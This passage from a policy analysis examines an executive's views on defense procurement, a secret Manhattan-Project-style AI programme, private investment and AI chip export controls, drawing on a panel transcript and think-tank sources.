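John Serafini, the other speaker and chief executive of the satellite company HawkEye 360, gave the best evidence on purchasing. He said that for years the government gave start-ups research money and small trial contracts but rarely followed up with large purchases, so many of the companies died. He saw real improvement from the later Biden years onward, partly because Ukraine had shown which products worked in combat. Serafini sells to the same customers as Jablokov, so he has a stake too. The main objection to Jablokov's approach is that every extra supplier needs its own authorisation and maintenance, and gives attackers another possible way in. An agency with a small technical staff may be safer with two suppliers than with six if it can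 supervise only two.

The evidence that he supports large-scale public investment is less certain. One speaker on the panel called for technology in the style of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He said AI used to be like that, but people now publish papers and file patents, and "we've given up our strategic advantage in the early lead that we had". The transcript attributes this to Serafini, but the next answer, labelled Jablokov, describes the founding of a satellite company, so the transcriber almost certainly swapped the names. If so, this is the closest Jablokov has come to saying that the United States lost its lead through openness. However, the speaker was complaining about papers and patents and did not mention model weights.

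A secret programme would make it harder for rivals to learn from American research, but it would also give up much of what made the field grow. Jablokov's example was speech recognition, which he said the intelligence agencies had in the 1970s, but universities published some of that decade's best-known speech research with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Taxpayers would also have to replace the private money behind today's leading models if companies could no longer sell them. The proposal also conflicts with Jablokov's later remark on the same panel that breakthroughs come as "curve balls" from unexpected places. He pointed out that DeepSeek did not come from Huawei or Baidu, two of China's best-known technology companies, yet a government choosing teams for a Manhattan Project would probably have picked companies like Huawei.

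Serafini asked for easier rules for investors from allied countries, but Jablokov proposed no change in how private capital reaches defense companies. Fatima Faisal Khan argues in the Institute for Security and Technology's *National security, competition, and risk reduction* that venture investors move quickly but tend to avoid chips and advanced manufacturing, where returns take years, and that government could share some of the risk.

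He does not discuss export controls in these interviews. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, defended them before a Senate committee as a way to preserve American advantages. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. An expert comment on the bill, Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), warned that limits on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Delaying China could still be worthwhile, but Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* notes that Beijing has answered the controls with licensing rules on rare earths and other critical minerals, which American defense manufacturers need.
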